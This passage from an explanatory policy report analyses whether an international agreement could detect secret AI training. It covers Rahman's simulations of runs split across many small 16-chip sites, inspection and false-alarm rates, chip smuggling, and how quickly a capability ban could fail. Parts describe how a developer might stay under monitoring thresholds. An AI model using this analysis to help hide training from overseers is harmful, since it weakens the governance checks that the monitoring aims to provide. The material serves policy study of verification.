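The tests with slow links involve smaller models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, matched training in a single data centre on standard benchmarks. Rahman reports that the developers of Covenant-72B, released this year, compressed the data exchanged during training 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. Ansari considers it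 unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier, but warns that monitors could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade.

Rahman simulated larger runs. The imagined developer keeps every site within MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, with 100-megabit connections and at most two years for training:

| Compute of the run | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
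|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

(The first run slightly overshoots its target.)

So a developer could break MIRI's limit with two small server rooms. Matching today's frontier models would be harder, because each site has little memory and the developer has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. Even the $3.8 billion project would only produce a model about as good as one trained with GPT-4's compute. Rahman's assumptions are mostly pessimistic about performance at scales nobody has tested, so a real developer might do better.

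Using thousands of sites also makes discovery more likely. Parshall's estimate of 5,400 random inspections assumed that about 130 small clusters could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 4,706 clusters among the same 235,000 candidate sites, about 150 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding one. A looser agreement that left larger clusters unregistered would lose much of this advantage, because the developer would need fewer sites. Rahman recommends limiting the total memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, which would keep hidden models small.

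### Would a secret project fall behind?

The case for accepting incomplete coverage is that a small secret project would either fall behind the leading companies or get caught. Such a project would need more compute than its final training run uses. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of spending on research and development compute at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the share were a third, a project planning a final run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 10²⁶ FLOP in total, which would keep the 10,000 chips busy for 300 days instead of 100.

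A project that copies published methods might need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figures fit this, but Z.ai's do not. A project that develops its own improvements will need compute to test them, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

The project would also need skilled researchers, and MIRI's draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. The need for researchers would be a weaker safeguard if AI systems could do the research themselves, and OpenAI hopes to have such a system by March 2028.

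A secret project might not have to train a frontier model. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. A group that stole a finished model could improve it with much less compute than the original training took. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit for such further training, one tenth of its main limit.

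### How much coverage is enough?

Partial coverage is useful for **export controls** because stopping any smuggled chip makes some difference. But even a small share of the world's chips could greatly increase China's compute. If 1% of a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally, those 2 million would add more than half to the 3.5 million that Chinese companies might otherwise own in 2028. At 3%, the share that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken by the end of 2025, the smuggled chips would nearly triple China's total. China would still have less than 5% of the world's compute, so the controls could preserve a wide American lead while failing to stop individual Chinese projects.

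**Slowing the frontier** requires good coverage of large clusters, but not of every chip. If an agreement let the largest permitted run double each year, from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 4 × 10²⁷ in 2028, a violator would need about 1.2 million H100s to match the 2028 limit in 100 days. That is more than any known data centre holds. A small project could keep up only if it had much better methods than the legal developers.

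In the US–China scenario described earlier, inspectors locate 70 to 85% of running compute. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, that would leave 30 to 60 million unlocated, enough for dozens of such runs if one owner could gather them. Most of those chips would probably be doing ordinary commercial work, but the monitor would need sales and ownership records to show that nobody was gathering them.

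**Banning a capability outright** is much harder, since one successful run anywhere breaks the ban. The argument about falling behind also fails, because the legal frontier stands still while the secret project catches up. Suppose the banned capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and 10,000 chips remain hidden. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time until those chips can reach it in a 100-day run is:

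ln(10²⁷ ÷ 3.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ ln(g)

That is about three years if *g* is 3, just under two years if it is 6, and ten months if it is 60. Monitoring alone would only delay the ban's failure.

MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research. Without those restrictions, the draft projects that the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink threefold a year, so the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about two chips after two years. Research bans are difficult to verify and would stop some harmless work, so there is strong reason to doubt that a permanent ban is practical. If someone trained a banned model anyway, governments would also have to monitor the small clusters that could run it. Barnett thinks containing the model might then be prohibitively difficult.

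Governments with more modest aims can accept more uncertainty. Barnett notes that rules based on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety tests, may not need comprehensive monitoring of training.

### How many honest sites would be accused?

Stricter limits also produce more false alarms, because they bring in more sites. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 data centres once a year, and ten of them hide forbidden work. The check catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 1% of honest sites:

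Honest sites flagged: 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100
Violators flagged: 10 × 90% = 9

Only 9 of the 109 accusations, or 8%, would be correct. Monthly checks with the same error rate would produce about 1,200 false accusations a year.

If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, only one of the 100 honest sites would still be flagged, along with eight of the nine violators. But some honest sites would fail both checks for the same reason. Cryptocurrency mines, for instance, run day and night, as AI sites do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A mine could look like an AI site in both power-meter readings and infrared satellite images, but an inspector who went inside could tell the difference.

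A limit that applied only above 10 megawatts would cover far fewer sites. The 2023 estimate is 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size, so a 1% error rate would lead to 3 to 13 false accusations per round of checks, compared with 100 to 300 for the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts.

Governments would need much stronger evidence to act on an alarm under MIRI's draft than under export controls. A false alarm under export controls might lead to an inspection and some paperwork for a company, while a finding under the draft that someone was secretly working towards superintelligence could lead to sanctions or action to disrupt the project.
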